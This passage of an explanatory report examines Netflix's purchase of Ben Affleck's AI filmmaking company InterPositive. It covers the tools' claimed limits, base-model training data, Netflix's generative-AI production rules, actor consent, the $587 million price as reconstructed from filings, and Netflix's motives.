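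Netflix appears willing to let its artists use both. TheWrap reported that InterPositive's model will work with tools from Eyeline and from outside suppliers. For the close-up on the roof, an artist might take the generated shadow as a separate layer, soften its edge by hand and leave the performer's eyes as the camera recorded them.

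## What limits were built into the tools, and what do they leave open?

Affleck and Netflix have claimed four limits for InterPositive's tools. In a statement Netflix published in March 2026, Affleck writes that the models focus on filmmaking techniques "rather than performances", that the datasets and models are "deliberately smaller", and that built-in "restraints" leave creative decisions to artists. The fourth comes from the accompanying video, in which Affleck told filmmakers they could use "your own model", as Michigan Public reported. That implies that a production keeps its footage and whatever a model learns from it, though the written announcement doesn't state this explicitly.

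| Claimed limit | What kind of limit it is | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques, not performances | Partly technical, for the soundstage dataset | Anyone Netflix lets inspect the dataset |
| Smaller datasets and models | Technical, with no published figures | Netflix's engineers |
| Artists make the creative decisions | A promise, unless a filmmaker's contract includes it | The filmmakers, each for their own film |
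| Each production keeps its footage and model | So far a promise, though software or a contract could enforce it | Netflix, or an auditor with access to the training records |

The captioner patent is the best evidence for the focus on technique. Follows thinks it supports InterPositive's claim to be helping filmmakers, and he doubts that anyone except the most ardent opponents of AI would mind a model that describes how a crew shot a scene. The labels he lists cover lenses, camera movement and framing, but not acting. However, a video model also learns from the pictures. Training software normally measures the model's error over the whole frame, so a model that learns how a long lens renders a face also learns something about faces.

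Training on dailies weakens the limit much more, because dailies consist largely of performances. A production model has to learn what the actors look like and how they move to keep them consistent from shot to shot. It therefore can't be learning "techniques rather than performances," though that phrase may fairly describe the soundstage dataset.

The 2024 patent application raises a similar doubt. The A.V. Club quotes its aim of helping the creative process "without supplanting the creative vision and direction of human filmmakers", but the application also projects the 70% saving on background actors and stand-ins that Moneywise repeats. Background actors are performers too, and a production that pays for far fewer of them must either film emptier scenes or create the missing people with software.

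Because its dataset is smaller, InterPositive could list every person who appears in its soundstage footage and show what each agreed to, which nobody could do for billions of clips from the internet. But a small dataset doesn't prevent misuse, since hobbyists have fine-tuned image models to reproduce one person's face from a few dozen photographs.

Affleck and Netflix haven't published a list of the "restraints". Real ones might require filmed footage before the software runs, limit changes to the area an artist has marked, or block the generation of a recognisable actor until someone records that actor's consent. An outside tester could check any of these in an afternoon. Affleck writes that the restraints "protect creative intent", which in practice probably means the director's plan for a scene, and he doesn't mention the actor's interests there. Some coverage has described firmer limits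 than he did. The A.V. Club summarised the March statement as ruling out images made from prompts and "human-replacing trickery", but the statement contains neither rule.

Whether a film's material stays separate depends on how the engineers train the model. If they store what the model learns from each film in a small additional file, as with LoRA, they can lock that file away or delete it. If they update a shared model instead, one film's influence spreads through weights that other films also use, and it is very hard to remove. Even with separate files, the engineers will learn which settings work and use that knowledge on the next film.

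The phrase "your own model" may not mean that the filmmaker owns the model. Netflix usually owns the films it commissions, including the unused footage, so it would probably also own a model trained on that footage. An independent producer who only licenses a finished film to Netflix would have a stronger claim to a model trained on its footage.

### What the base model learned from

The News International reported that Affleck was uncomfortable with AI models trained on his peers' work. The same concern could apply to his own tools, because his team started from open models. If those models were trained on his peers' films, InterPositive's tools benefit from those films too.

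AsiaOne's *Ben Affleck explains his 'really simple' approach to using AI* (2026) quotes a more recent comment Affleck made to The Hollywood Reporter, that his willingness to use an AI tool depends on what it "trains on or has learned from". A fine-tuned model has learned from everything its base model learned from, so by that standard the base model's training data matters at least as much as the eight months on the soundstage.

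Tailoring a model to a film doesn't establish that anyone had permission to use the earlier training material, though custom models are sometimes promoted as a solution to the copyright problem. An article reposted by TechYes as *Ai model netflix interpositive ben affleck* (2026) describes a new type of model that developers tailor to each project while "avoiding issues like potential copyright infringement". Developers of open video models seldom publish a full list of their training material. Alibaba's researchers say they used publicly accessible data and material from in-house sources for Wan 2.1. A trailer on YouTube is publicly accessible, but the studio that posted it may never have agreed to its use in training.

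The law may allow AI companies to train on copyrighted work without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained language models on books without permission, though one of them held that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use. Film companies' claims against image and video generators involve different facts. Affleck's stated discomfort is an ethical objection as well as a commercial one, and a court victory for AI companies would not remove it.

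If InterPositive used a base model whose developer had licensed its footage, Affleck could settle most of the argument by naming it. For example, Lightricks, an Israeli software company, says it trained its open LTX video models on material licensed from companies including Getty Images and Shutterstock. The first LTX video model came out in late 2024, too late for InterPositive's earliest work, but the team could have switched to it.

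If they didn't, he could still argue that the base model contributes only general knowledge, such as how cloth folds and where shadows fall, while the actors, sets and look of the picture come from the production's own footage. No individual director loses much when software uses that knowledge to paint out a safety wire, and many directors might want the tool. This is a decent argument about harm, but it doesn't address consent, since the people whose films trained the model had no say. It is also weaker for effects artists, because the model may have learned from their finished shots how to do work they would otherwise be paid for.

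The argument gets weaker as a tool's styles become more recognisable. Beverly Boy reports that the filing for a consumer app includes a filter called "Classic 70's mob movie". InterPositive could have recreated that look on its soundstage. If it didn't, the model would have to learn the look from real films of the period, most likely through the base model.

Netflix is the outside party most likely to know whether the base model was fully licensed, because the buyer of a software company normally asks which models and data went into the product. If it was, Netflix had good reason to say so publicly. Barmack describes Hollywood as being in "full AI panic mode" in the weeks around the deal, particularly over models trained on copyrighted work. Netflix's announcement mentions the soundstage dataset but not the base model. The omission is weak evidence, but it makes a fully licensed base model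 somewhat less likely.

### Netflix's rules for productions

Netflix had rules for generative AI before it bought InterPositive. In August 2025 it published *Using Generative AI in Content Production* on its help site for production partners. Cineuropa's *Netflix unveils guidelines for the use of generative AI in content production* calls these Netflix's first comprehensive guidelines on the subject. The August 2025 version still appears to be in force in December 2026. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted its principles in November 2025, and the trade press doesn't seem to have reported a revision since.

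Before using generative AI, partners have to consider whether five statements are true of their plan, as TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* sets out:

- The output doesn't copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
- The tool doesn't store or reuse the production's material, or train on it.
- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible, to protect what the production puts into it.
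- The generated material is temporary and won't be part of what the production delivers.
- Nobody uses the tool to replace or create an actor's performance, or to do union-covered work, without consent.

Partners must tell their Netflix contact in advance even about low-risk uses such as mood boards and temporary mock-ups, according to Cineuropa. A partner who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of the five questions must ask that contact for guidance and may need written approval, according to the text Willison quotes. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* lists changes to a character or performance and AI material in the final product among the uses that always need written approval. Netflix also tells partners to avoid fabricated content that viewers could mistake for real events. It bars them from training models on material they haven't cleared, according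 to Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*.

Ordinary use of InterPositive's tools would fail two of the five principles, because the model trains on a production's dailies and its output is meant for the finished film. ETCentric describes training on material destined for Netflix as "off-limits", but under the wording Willison quotes, failing a principle leads to a request for approval, so Netflix can make exceptions. Since March 2026, Netflix has owned the software it would be approving.

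The ban on training makes sense for tools from other companies, because Netflix doesn't want unreleased footage to leak from a software supplier or to improve a model its competitors use. Buying InterPositive removes much of that risk for Netflix. A director may worry instead that Netflix will use the footage to improve a tool for other people's films, and the five principles give a director no clear right to object. The principles also don't cover where a base model's training footage came from.

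Another gap comes from how Netflix defines generative AI. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes Netflix's description of tools that "rapidly generate new and creatively unique media". Creating a missing shot clearly fits that description, but painting a wire out of a shot of a brick wall arguably doesn't. No Film School noted that many reports say InterPositive is not a generative video company. If Netflix took the same view, it could treat many of the tools' uses as outside the guidance. But the patent examiner, in the record that Prosecution Insights reproduces, described Affleck's inventions as using production data and AI "to enhance video content generation". That description is more accurate for software that can supply a shot nobody filmed.

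Netflix extends the principles to suppliers who build their own workflows from several AI tools, so a production can't avoid them by sending the work to an effects company. But Netflix depends on its partners to tell it what they are doing. Knobbe Martens reports that Mark Lezama, one of its copyright litigators, made this point to World Trademark Review. The rules matter most where actors have little other protection. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* points out that Netflix operates in 190 countries and that Hollywood's union agreements don't apply in many of them.

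### Where technique ends and performance begins

The close-up in the wrong light is the easier of two test cases. The cinematographer usually sets the light on an actor's face, and a colourist often changes it months later. A rough way to separate technique from performance is to ask whether the crew could have made the same change on set without the actor doing anything differently. By that test, moving a lamp would count as technique and widening a smile would count as performance.

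By this test, relighting is technique as long as the tool leaves the actor's expression alone. The artist can check whether the tool has accidentally changed the half-smile, but the actor usually isn't there to object if it has. A production could solve this cheaply by keeping both versions and showing them to the actor whenever the difference is visible.

Under Netflix's guidance, significant changes to a performance's emotional tone, delivery or intent need the actor's documented consent. It is less clear how this applies to lighting changes made with software. Light from below can make a friendly face look threatening, which changes the emotional tone, but it would be strange to require consent for an effect the director could have produced with a lamp. Consent makes more sense when the software changes what the actor did.

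Some cases are hard to judge by the rough test. A make-up artist can put drops of glycerine on an actor's cheek to make the character seem to be crying. Editing can change a performance just as much, and directors have long used it in ways the actors didn't choose. The Soviet filmmaker Lev Kuleshov is said to have cut the same shot of an actor's face next to a bowl of soup, a coffin and a woman, and viewers thought they saw hunger, grief and desire. But Kuleshov's actor did make the expression that viewers saw, whereas a generative model can produce footage of an actor making a movement that never happened.

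A missing shot in which an actor appears is a difficult case. If the shot shows only feet leaving a ledge, the production could have filmed a double in the same shoes, and few people would call it the actor's performance. The shot might still count as union-covered work under Netflix's rules, because the double would have been paid. A shot of the character walking away is less clear, since an actor may have worked for weeks on that walk.

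Generating a reaction shot, by contrast, would create a new performance. Suppose a character learns that a friend has died, and the editor has no usable shot of the actor's face. A production model may have hundreds of examples of that face, some of them sad, and could generate a convincing expression of grief. But the actor never decided how this character would grieve. Netflix's rules require consent for such a performance, and union contracts add their own terms for digital replicas. The limits Affleck has described would not prevent it, because he lists missing shots among the tools' uses and makes no exception for shots with actors in them.

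Consent also protects actors much more when they give it after watching the generated reaction, because they know what they are agreeing to. A clause signed before filming could cover shots that nobody has thought of yet.

### When the director and the studio disagree

In Netflix's announcement, Affleck promises that decisions will stay with "artists", and Bela Bajaria, Netflix's chief content officer, says artists should have "the power to decide how their films and shows are made". Neither explains which artist they mean, and artists can disagree. An actor, for example, may dislike a relit close-up that the director loves. When the director and the studio disagree, the director's contract normally settles it. The studio can overrule most directors, because only some established ones have final cut, the right to decide which version the studio releases.

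Cheng reports Affleck saying that Netflix gave him no notes on *Animals*. In January 2026, Matt Damon had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Netflix urged the two of them to restate a film's plot "three or four times" for distracted viewers, and Affleck tried to correct that impression at the Screentime conference. He may be right about his own film, but he is an Oscar-winning director and a senior advisor to Netflix who had just sold it a company, so his treatment is a poor guide to what a first-time director can expect.

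A production model could also give the studio more power. Suppose Netflix wants the actor on the roof to look back with regret before jumping, and the director doesn't. Without AI, the studio would probably have to bring the actor back for a reshoot, and the actor might side with the director. With a production model, an effects artist could generate the look after the director had left the film. The main obstacle would then be the actor's consent, but only if the studio asked for it.

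Contracts could deal with this by stating who may run the model, who must approve a generated shot of an actor, and when the studio must delete the model. The deletion date matters for sequels and trailers, which a studio may make years later with a different director. Netflix hasn't published any such terms for InterPositive's tools. A director with final cut could probably negotiate them, but a newcomer would have to accept Netflix's standard terms.

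## How much did Netflix pay?

Netflix almost certainly paid about $587 million in cash for InterPositive, though it has never publicly linked that price to the company. The figure comes from an unnamed purchase in Netflix's accounts that matches the announced deal in timing and size. The sellers may receive a further payment, but the accounts suggest it would be small compared with the price.

The first reported figure was higher, at up to $600 million. Bloomberg published it on 11 March 2026, six days after the announcement. Its unnamed sources said the cash price was lower and that InterPositive's owners would receive a further payment, called an earnout, if the company met certain performance targets.

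The cash figure is in Note 6 of Netflix's quarterly report (10-Q) for January to March 2026. The note lists one completed acquisition, in March, for about $587 million "consisting of cash consideration". Netflix's cash flow statement shows $585.7 million spent on acquisitions in the same quarter. The difference of about $1.3 million is probably cash that InterPositive held, because US companies normally subtract an acquired company's cash from the amount they report paying for it.

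Note 6 doesn't name the company, but several facts point to InterPositive. Netflix said in its 16 April shareholder letter that it had acquired InterPositive in March, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site. The cash flow figure covers every acquisition in the quarter, so it leaves almost no room for a second purchase. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) shows no spending on acquisitions from April to June, so Netflix can't have paid most of the price in that quarter. Bloomberg's sources had described a cash price below $600 million five weeks before the quarterly report came out.

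The $587 million was very likely for InterPositive. Otherwise, Netflix must have bought another company in the same month, for about the price Bloomberg had reported, without anyone noticing, and paid next to nothing for InterPositive.

### When the price became public

Netflix's executives signed the first-quarter report on Friday 17 April 2026, the day after Netflix (2026) announced its results. *Ben Affleck's big payday* (Gray, 2026), a Daily Mail article that credits The Hollywood Reporter, dates the second-quarter report to Friday 17 July. That was also the day after Netflix published its results for the quarter. The article mentions that the price was already in the first-quarter report, but wrongly dates that report to May.

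The price had been public for three months when most of the press reported it. The Express Tribune wrote that the July filing ended "months of speculation", and TechRadar's *Netflix shows its love for AI once again* attributed the figure to Netflix's "recent" 10-Q.

The sentence in the April report was easy to miss. It is two lines long, doesn't name a company, and comes just before the account of Netflix's failed bid for Warner Bros., which was far bigger news. PPC Land's long review of the quarter, published on 17 April, discusses InterPositive but doesn't give a price. Reporters had more reason to look by July, because Netflix had just told shareholders how widely its productions were using generative AI.

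The July report also gives some evidence that the reported price has not changed. US rules give a buyer up to a year to correct its first figures for an acquisition, and the wording Gray quotes from the report still lists $587 million in cash.

### Is there an earnout?

The filing doesn't rule out an earnout, though some reports say it does or come close to saying so. SentiSense's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Startup for $587 Million* concludes that Netflix made an all-cash purchase "rather than a structure weighted toward performance earnouts". The filing supports that, because Netflix had paid out nearly all the money by the end of March. But a buyer can pay an earnout in cash too, and there could be a small one on top of the $587 million. Whether it would appear in the accounts depends on what the sellers have to do to collect it.

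US accounting rules generally treat a payment that sellers receive for meeting targets as part of the purchase price. On the day of the purchase, the buyer estimates what the promised payment is worth, adds that amount to the price and records a debt of the same size. Suppose Netflix had promised the sellers $20 million if 50 productions used the tools by the end of 2028, and put the odds at 40%. The promise would add about $8 million to the purchase price, or slightly less after adjusting for the delay in payment.

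Netflix's figures rule out an earnout valued at $8 million. The purchase price exceeds the cash spent by only about $1.3 million, and that difference has to include both any earnout and the cash InterPositive brought with it. Even with rounding, Netflix can't have valued an earnout of this kind at more than about $2 million. Either the sellers don't have one, or Netflix thought they were unlikely to collect much from it.

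But if a seller would lose a payment by leaving the company, the buyer has to treat it as pay for future work, whatever the contract calls it. In the example, a $20 million bonus for sellers who stay and meet the target wouldn't count toward the purchase price. Netflix would record it as a staff cost of roughly $1.7 million a quarter for about three years. Nobody outside the company could identify that amount, because Netflix spent $960 million on technology and development in the first quarter alone.

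An arrangement of this second kind best reconciles Bloomberg's report with the accounts. Buyers of small technology companies often use such payments to keep the team together, and InterPositive's value depends heavily on a few people. If Bloomberg's maximum of $600 million was exact, the extra would be about $13 million, or 2% of the price. The true maximum could be somewhat higher or lower, because $600 million is a round number from people who weren't speaking on the record.

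The filing shows that Netflix paid a fixed sum up front for almost everything, but not whether it owes anyone more. Netflix has to describe an earnout in detail only if the acquisition is material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. This one probably isn't, since it amounts to less than 1% of Netflix's $61 billion in assets. The annual report due in early 2027 may add details, though Netflix could reasonably leave the subject out again.

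The $587 million also excludes the fees Netflix paid its own lawyers and bankers, which US companies record as expenses. Netflix has discussed those costs only together with the costs of the Warner Bros. bid.

### What Affleck received

Affleck shared the $587 million price with co-owners, although headlines called it his "$587m Netflix payday." The size of his stake isn't public. If he still held 80% of the company, he received about $470 million before tax, and if he held 40%, about $235 million.

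Affleck's pay as senior advisor would be on top of his share of the purchase price, as would anything Artists Equity earns from its first-look deal with Netflix. Neither amount is known. US listed companies publish individual pay only for their directors and top executives. Affleck is neither, so his share may never become public unless he or another owner discloses it.

### The price in proportion

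For a company of 16 people, $587 million is about $37 million per employee. OpenAI agreed to a higher price per employee in 2025, when it offered about $6.5 billion in shares for io, the hardware company co-founded by the designer Jony Ive. io had about 55 staff, so the price was nearly $120 million each.

A price per employee is a crude measure, because Netflix also bought patents, a trained model, the soundstage dataset and Affleck's help. Netflix recorded the purchase as a business combination, the accounting category for taking over a working business. US rules don't allow that label when nearly all the value lies in a single asset, such as one piece of software, so Netflix's accountants must have judged that the company was worth a good deal more than its model. They would also have had to split the price between assets such as patents and software and a remainder called goodwill, which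 includes the team's skills. Netflix hasn't published the split.

The price is much higher than the cost of repeating the work. If each of the 16 team members had cost $1 million a year for four years, which is generous for a young company, wages would total $64 million. Eight months of filming on a soundstage might add tens of millions more. Netflix paid several times that sum, so it must have highly valued getting the tools sooner, having this particular team, or keeping both away from competitors.

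Netflix could easily afford the $587 million price. It was 21% of the $2.8 billion fee that Netflix received in February when its deal to buy Warner Bros. ended. It was also about 3% of a year's spending on films and series, based on the $9.8 billion of content that Netflix added to its books in the first half of 2026. From April to June, Netflix spent eight times that price buying back its own shares.

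Netflix spent just under $2 billion on technology and development in the first half of the year. InterPositive cost as much as 15% of what Netflix would spend in a full year at that rate. That spending includes work on the streaming service itself, such as the app and its recommendations.

Netflix has made few acquisitions to compare with InterPositive. FilmTake's *Netflix’s $600 Million AI Bet on the Future of Film Production* points out that Netflix has historically preferred to build its own technology. Its largest known completed purchase was the Roald Dahl Story Company in 2021, reportedly for about $700 million. InterPositive cost about 84% as much, before adjusting for inflation.

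The two purchases carry different risks. The Dahl company owns the rights to *Matilda* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, which already earned money from books, films and stage shows. British copyright in Dahl's books lasts until the end of 2060. InterPositive's patents should last into the 2040s if Netflix keeps renewing them, but its software may become outdated much sooner. The video models of 2022 were little use to film crews by 2025, and Netflix will have to keep retraining and replacing whatever it bought. InterPositive also had no publicly known customers or revenue before the sale.

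### Earning the money back

Netflix could recover the $587 million price over five years by making productions cheaper by about $117 million a year, or 0.6% of its $20 billion annual content spending. This calculation leaves out two costs, so the savings would need to be larger.

One is the cost of capital, the return Netflix could have earned by using the money elsewhere. If that return is 8% a year, the saving needed rises to about $147 million. The other is the cost of running the team and its computers. Netflix hasn't published a figure, so the table uses an assumed $50 million a year. The actual cost could be much higher or lower.

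| Costs included | Saving needed each year | Share of all content spending | Share if the tools can help with only half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price alone | $117 million | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Price and cost of capital | $147 million | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Price, capital and running costs | $197 million | 1.0% | 2.0% |

The last column is more realistic. InterPositive's tools are for live-action films and series, but much of Netflix's spending goes on live sport, animation and programmes that other companies have already finished. Productions that Netflix owns made up 46% of the content costs it charged against income in the first quarter. Some licensed series could also use the tools, since outside studios make them specially for Netflix, so half is a reasonable guess for the share of spending the tools could affect.

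Saving 2% across all those productions is much harder than saving 2% on one film. Many comedies and dramas have few effects shots, and TheWrap reported in March that the software wasn't ready for every production. If only a fifth of the eligible spending went on productions that used the tools, those productions would have to save 10% on average to reach 2% overall. That is the low end of the range InterPositive projected in its 2024 patent application, and the projection covered only below-the-line costs.

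In the application's worked example, the tools save $7 million on a $32.1 million film. At that rate, 28 such films a year would cover the full $197 million. If the real saving is a tenth as large, Netflix would need about 280 films of that size every year, far more than it makes. Since the sale, Netflix has reported savings only for particular sequences, not for whole film budgets.

Some of the benefit may never appear as lower spending. A director who can relight a scene cheaply may spend the money saved on another scene, giving Netflix a better film for the same budget. That could be worth a lot if it keeps subscribers, but the gain would be very hard to trace to InterPositive.

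Netflix should count only the savings beyond those a rival's software would have provided. Suppose InterPositive's tools cut costs by 2% on $10 billion of productions, and tools Netflix could have licensed would have cut them by 1.5%. The purchase then gains Netflix $50 million a year, plus the licence fees it avoids. Excluding those fees, Netflix would need almost twelve years to recover the price, and longer after counting the cost of capital and of running the team.

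## Why did Netflix buy the company?

Netflix bought InterPositive mainly to speed up its use of generative AI in making films and series. It had planned the purchase before it lost out on buying Warner Bros. It probably also wanted Affleck himself, because the tools are useless to Netflix unless directors agree to try them.

Netflix (2026) told shareholders in an April letter that generative AI could make content, its "single largest area of spend", "even more impactful", and that it had bought InterPositive to "accelerate this opportunity". On an earnings call the same day, Ted Sarandos, one of Netflix's two chief executives, said InterPositive's technology differed from other AI video software because it was made "specifically for filmmakers". He added that creators who had spent time with the tools were interested in them (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Netflix, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings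 Call Transcripts*, 2026).

Sarandos named no creators and gave no numbers. He was also describing interest since the sale, which can't fully explain the decision to buy. But Netflix may have seen some interest earlier. TheWrap reported that Affleck's team began showing the tools to outsiders a few months before the end of 2025. Elizabeth Stone, the technology chief, told TheWrap that Netflix was impressed by the team's rigour and its clear idea of what filmmakers needed the tools to do.

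Greg Peters, the other chief executive, told investors that Netflix looks to develop its own AI where it has unusual and plentiful data, and where a product or business process is large enough to give a good return on the technology. He named content production, the viewer's experience of the service, and advertising as such areas.

Production easily passes the test of size, since Netflix planned to spend about $20 billion on films and series in 2026. The data test is harder to pass. Netflix recommends programmes using the viewing habits of more than 325 million paying households, and each household's choices help it guess what others will like. Dailies would become more useful together in this way only if Netflix trained one model on footage from many productions. If it instead keeps each production's footage apart, as Affleck has implied, it will have hundreds of small, separate datasets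 of a kind any large studio could collect. Netflix would then have little distinctive data beyond the soundstage footage.

### Was it a response to losing Warner Bros.?

Several reporters presented the InterPositive purchase as Netflix's next move after a failed bid. No Film School wrote that Netflix "didn't wait long" afterward, and Fast Company opened its story with the bid's collapse days earlier.

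In early December 2025, Netflix agreed to buy Warner Bros.'s film and television studios, along with HBO and HBO Max. TheWrap's *Netflix Brushes Off Warner Bros. Deal Loss, Growth Concerns* values the deal at $83 billion. Paramount Skydance then made a hostile bid of $108 billion for the entire parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery, according to The Economist's *RedBird, a small firm doing big media deals* (2025). Netflix switched to an all-cash offer in January, and Paramount later raised its bid to $31 a share. On 26 February, Netflix (2026) announced that it would not match Paramount's price, calling Warner Bros. a "nice to have" and not a "must have". The agreement ended the next day, and Netflix collected a $2.8 billion termination fee.

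Netflix announced the InterPositive purchase six days later. That would have been very little time to find a company, examine its software and patents, and agree on a price of more than half a billion dollars.

Netflix's own forecast is stronger evidence that the purchase came first. Its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published on 20 January, forecast a profit margin for the year that allowed for about $275 million of "acquisition-related expenses". investingLive (2026) attributed the whole sum to Warner Bros., but Spence Neumann, the finance chief, told investors in April that it "wasn't just Warner Bros." and also included InterPositive, which Netflix hadn't yet announced when it made the forecast.

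The $275 million can't include the price of InterPositive, which was more than twice as large. It would cover only related costs, such as legal fees and the new staff's pay. Neumann didn't say how much of it was for InterPositive.

He spoke three months after the forecast, but he had little reason to invent the detail, and misleading investors about a forecast can lead to lawsuits. The January letter is also consistent with a second purchase, because it didn't attribute the expenses to Warner Bros. The Next Web dates Affleck's first talks with Netflix to the autumn of 2025, which also suggests an early start.

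Netflix was planning to buy InterPositive while it was still trying to buy Warner Bros. It had stopped buying back its own shares to save cash for the Warner Bros. deal and had arranged tens of billions of dollars in loans. This suggests that spare cash was not the reason for buying InterPositive.

Losing Warner Bros. made InterPositive slightly less valuable to Netflix. Under Peters's test of size, AI tools are worth more to a company that makes more films and series, and Warner Bros. would have added many. The loss may still have affected the timing. Neumann didn't say how far the talks had gone by January, and Netflix may have preferred to settle the larger deal before signing or announcing the smaller one.

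### Cost, staff, rivals and trust

Netflix's executives are careful when they talk about saving money. Moltenbrey's *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep’s clothing?* quotes Bela Bajaria, the content chief, from the video released with the announcement: "It's not always about cheaper, it's really about better." Sarandos made a similar remark in 2024, according to The Next Web, saying there is a bigger business in making content 10% better than in making it 50% cheaper.

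That is hard to believe if taken literally. Halving a $20 billion budget would save $10 billion a year, about a fifth of the revenue Netflix forecast for 2026. For the 10% improvement to be worth more, it would have to raise revenue by over a fifth without raising costs. Sarandos probably meant more loosely that viewers will leave if programmes get worse, however little they cost to make.

Netflix very likely bought InterPositive partly to make individual shots cheaper and spend the savings on other shots or other shows. It would surely like to get more from each dollar, and its negotiators would almost certainly have seen savings projections like those in InterPositive's patent application. Netflix is certainly not trying to shrink its total budget, since it forecast that the content costs it charges against revenue would grow by about 10% in 2026.

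The staff alone are a weaker explanation for the purchase. People who understand both film sets and video models are scarce, and Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each in 2025. But nobody has publicly identified an InterPositive engineer with that sort of reputation. Netflix could also have offered all 16 people very well-paid jobs for a fraction of $587 million, but it would not have got the patents, the soundstage dataset or, probably, Affleck.

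The Next Web gives more weight to "locking out competitors", and calls the exclusivity of the tools arguably the sharpest part of the deal. Netflix's decision not to sell them fits this view. However, a rival can download an open video model and fine-tune it on its own dailies, or rent an editing model from a company such as Runway. InterPositive's patents may block some methods, but not fine-tuning in general. Netflix may have gained a lead of a year or so, which would be useful but would not lock competitors out. It may also have feared that a competitor would buy the company first, though there are no reports of another bidder.

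There is better evidence that Netflix wanted filmmakers' trust. Stone told TheWrap that adoption would be "creator-led, not Netflix-led" and that Netflix would not impose the tools on productions. Netflix therefore needs filmmakers to choose the tools, which were still unfinished in March. An Oscar-winning director can call a doubtful colleague and discuss a scene that went wrong, which few software salespeople could do. InterPositive had considered using "ambassadors" to win directors over, and Affleck is the obvious choice. Netflix put him at the centre of both the announcement and the video.

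The tools could also help Netflix compete for projects. On the April call, Sarandos said that winning the most sought-after ones is "not just about paying the most because relationships really matter". In *What Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI filmmaking company really shows*, the media lawyer Lin Cherry (2026) describes the purchase as an investment in "creator-side infrastructure" and expects media companies to compete on their systems for making stories as well as for distributing them. If two studios offer a director the same budget and only one can fix a badly lit scene in an afternoon, that studio has an advantage, unless the director wants nothing to do with AI. Affleck's involvement may not change such a director's mind.

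### Affleck's other business with Netflix

Netflix signed a first-look deal with Artists Equity days before it announced the purchase. World Screen's *Netflix Inks First-Look Deal with Artists Equity* describes a multiyear agreement for streaming films. The deal followed the success of *The Rip*, a thriller starring Affleck and Damon that topped Netflix's global weekly chart for three weeks in early 2026. Shepparton News reports that Artists Equity will run the creative and production side of its Netflix films and keep a separate agreement with Sony Pictures for cinema films.

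Affleck's relationship with Netflix helped the sale. The Next Web writes that his first conversation with the company about InterPositive drew on contacts he had made through *The Rip*. No report suggests that the purchase and the film deal depended on each other. Netflix could get more films from Affleck and Damon through a film deal alone, and $587 million would be a very expensive way to keep them happy.

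The overlap creates a conflict of interest because Affleck's duty to Netflix could go against his own interests. For example, an executive might ask him, as senior advisor, whether the tools are ready for an expensive series. If they aren't, saying so would mean criticising his own work. He might also lose money, if the sellers are due further payments when productions use the tools. Netflix has a related problem when Artists Equity proposes a film. It may prefer a thriller that shows off the new software to an equally good one from a producer who doesn't use it.

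None of this means anyone has behaved badly. Netflix could deal with most of it by having other people test the tools and keeping Affleck out of decisions about Artists Equity's budgets. It hasn't published any such arrangement, and it probably doesn't have to, since Affleck isn't a board member, a top executive or, as far as is known, a large shareholder. In the meantime, his praise for the tools should be treated as a seller's opinion, even when he speaks as a film director.

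The position of RedBird Capital Partners, the investment firm behind Artists Equity, is stranger. Its founder, Gerry Cardinale, appeared with Affleck in the 2024 CNBC interview. The firm now writes on its website that Artists Equity "recently monetized Hollywood's first artificial intelligence company for filmmaking", which is almost certainly a reference to InterPositive.

If the wording is accurate, Artists Equity owned at least part of InterPositive, and RedBird probably received some of Netflix's money through its stake in Artists Equity. This is better evidence of a link than the earlier press claims, such as the rumour Moltenbrey mentions that Damon and Cardinale co-founded InterPositive. But investment firms like to take credit for profitable sales, and RedBird may be loosely crediting Artists Equity with a company that belonged to Affleck and a few others.

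RedBird also backed Paramount Skydance's hostile bid for Warner Bros., which Netflix was trying to buy too. It had put $2 billion into the merger that created Paramount Skydance, and it shares control of the company with the Ellison family. In the winter of 2025–26, RedBird was therefore helping Paramount outbid Netflix while quite possibly standing to profit from a sale of InterPositive to Netflix.

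Investment firms often have stakes in companies that compete with one another, and selling to a competitor of one of them isn't improper. The practical risk is that confidential information could reach a competitor, because Affleck may learn about Netflix's plans as an advisor and one of his business partners helps control a rival company. There is no evidence that anything has leaked.

RedBird's position also weakens the idea that the tools gave their owner a decisive advantage over other studios. If RedBird had believed that, it would have had a strong reason to steer InterPositive towards Paramount. But it may not have had the power to do so, or Netflix may have offered more.

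### Why Netflix didn't build or license the tools

On the April call, Sarandos said that Netflix had historically been "builders and not buyers". This is a fair description of its streaming technology, much of which it developed itself, but it is less accurate for visual effects. Netflix agreed in 2021 to buy Scanline VFX, an established effects company, and Vitrina's *Netflix Acquired Interpositive* reports that Netflix created today's Eyeline in 2025 by merging Scanline with Eyeline Studios. In December 2025, Netflix also bought another small technology company, the avatar maker Ready Player Me.

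Eyeline could probably have built something similar to InterPositive's tools. Its researchers had already published a system for relighting faces in video, and Netflix had used generative AI for an effects scene in *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science fiction series. But a research system that works on selected clips needs much more work before a film crew can use it under a deadline. Eyeline would have needed training footage and tools that working directors had tried. Affleck's team had spent four years on these, and his patents made a close copy legally risky. Netflix told shareholders it wanted to accelerate, and buying InterPositive was the quickest way to do that.

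By buying InterPositive, Netflix avoided relying on a tiny supplier that Paramount or Amazon could have bought at any time. It also avoided sending unreleased footage to an outside company for training, which its own production rules discourage. A good argument against the purchase is that a licence would have been much cheaper, and Netflix could have paid a fee for each production and dropped the software when something better came along.

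Netflix has kept some freedom to change its mind, because InterPositive's model will also work with other suppliers' tools. It is unclear how closely InterPositive's team will work with Eyeline. Vitrina says InterPositive will operate inside Eyeline, but Netflix announced only that the team would join Netflix.

### What other studios chose

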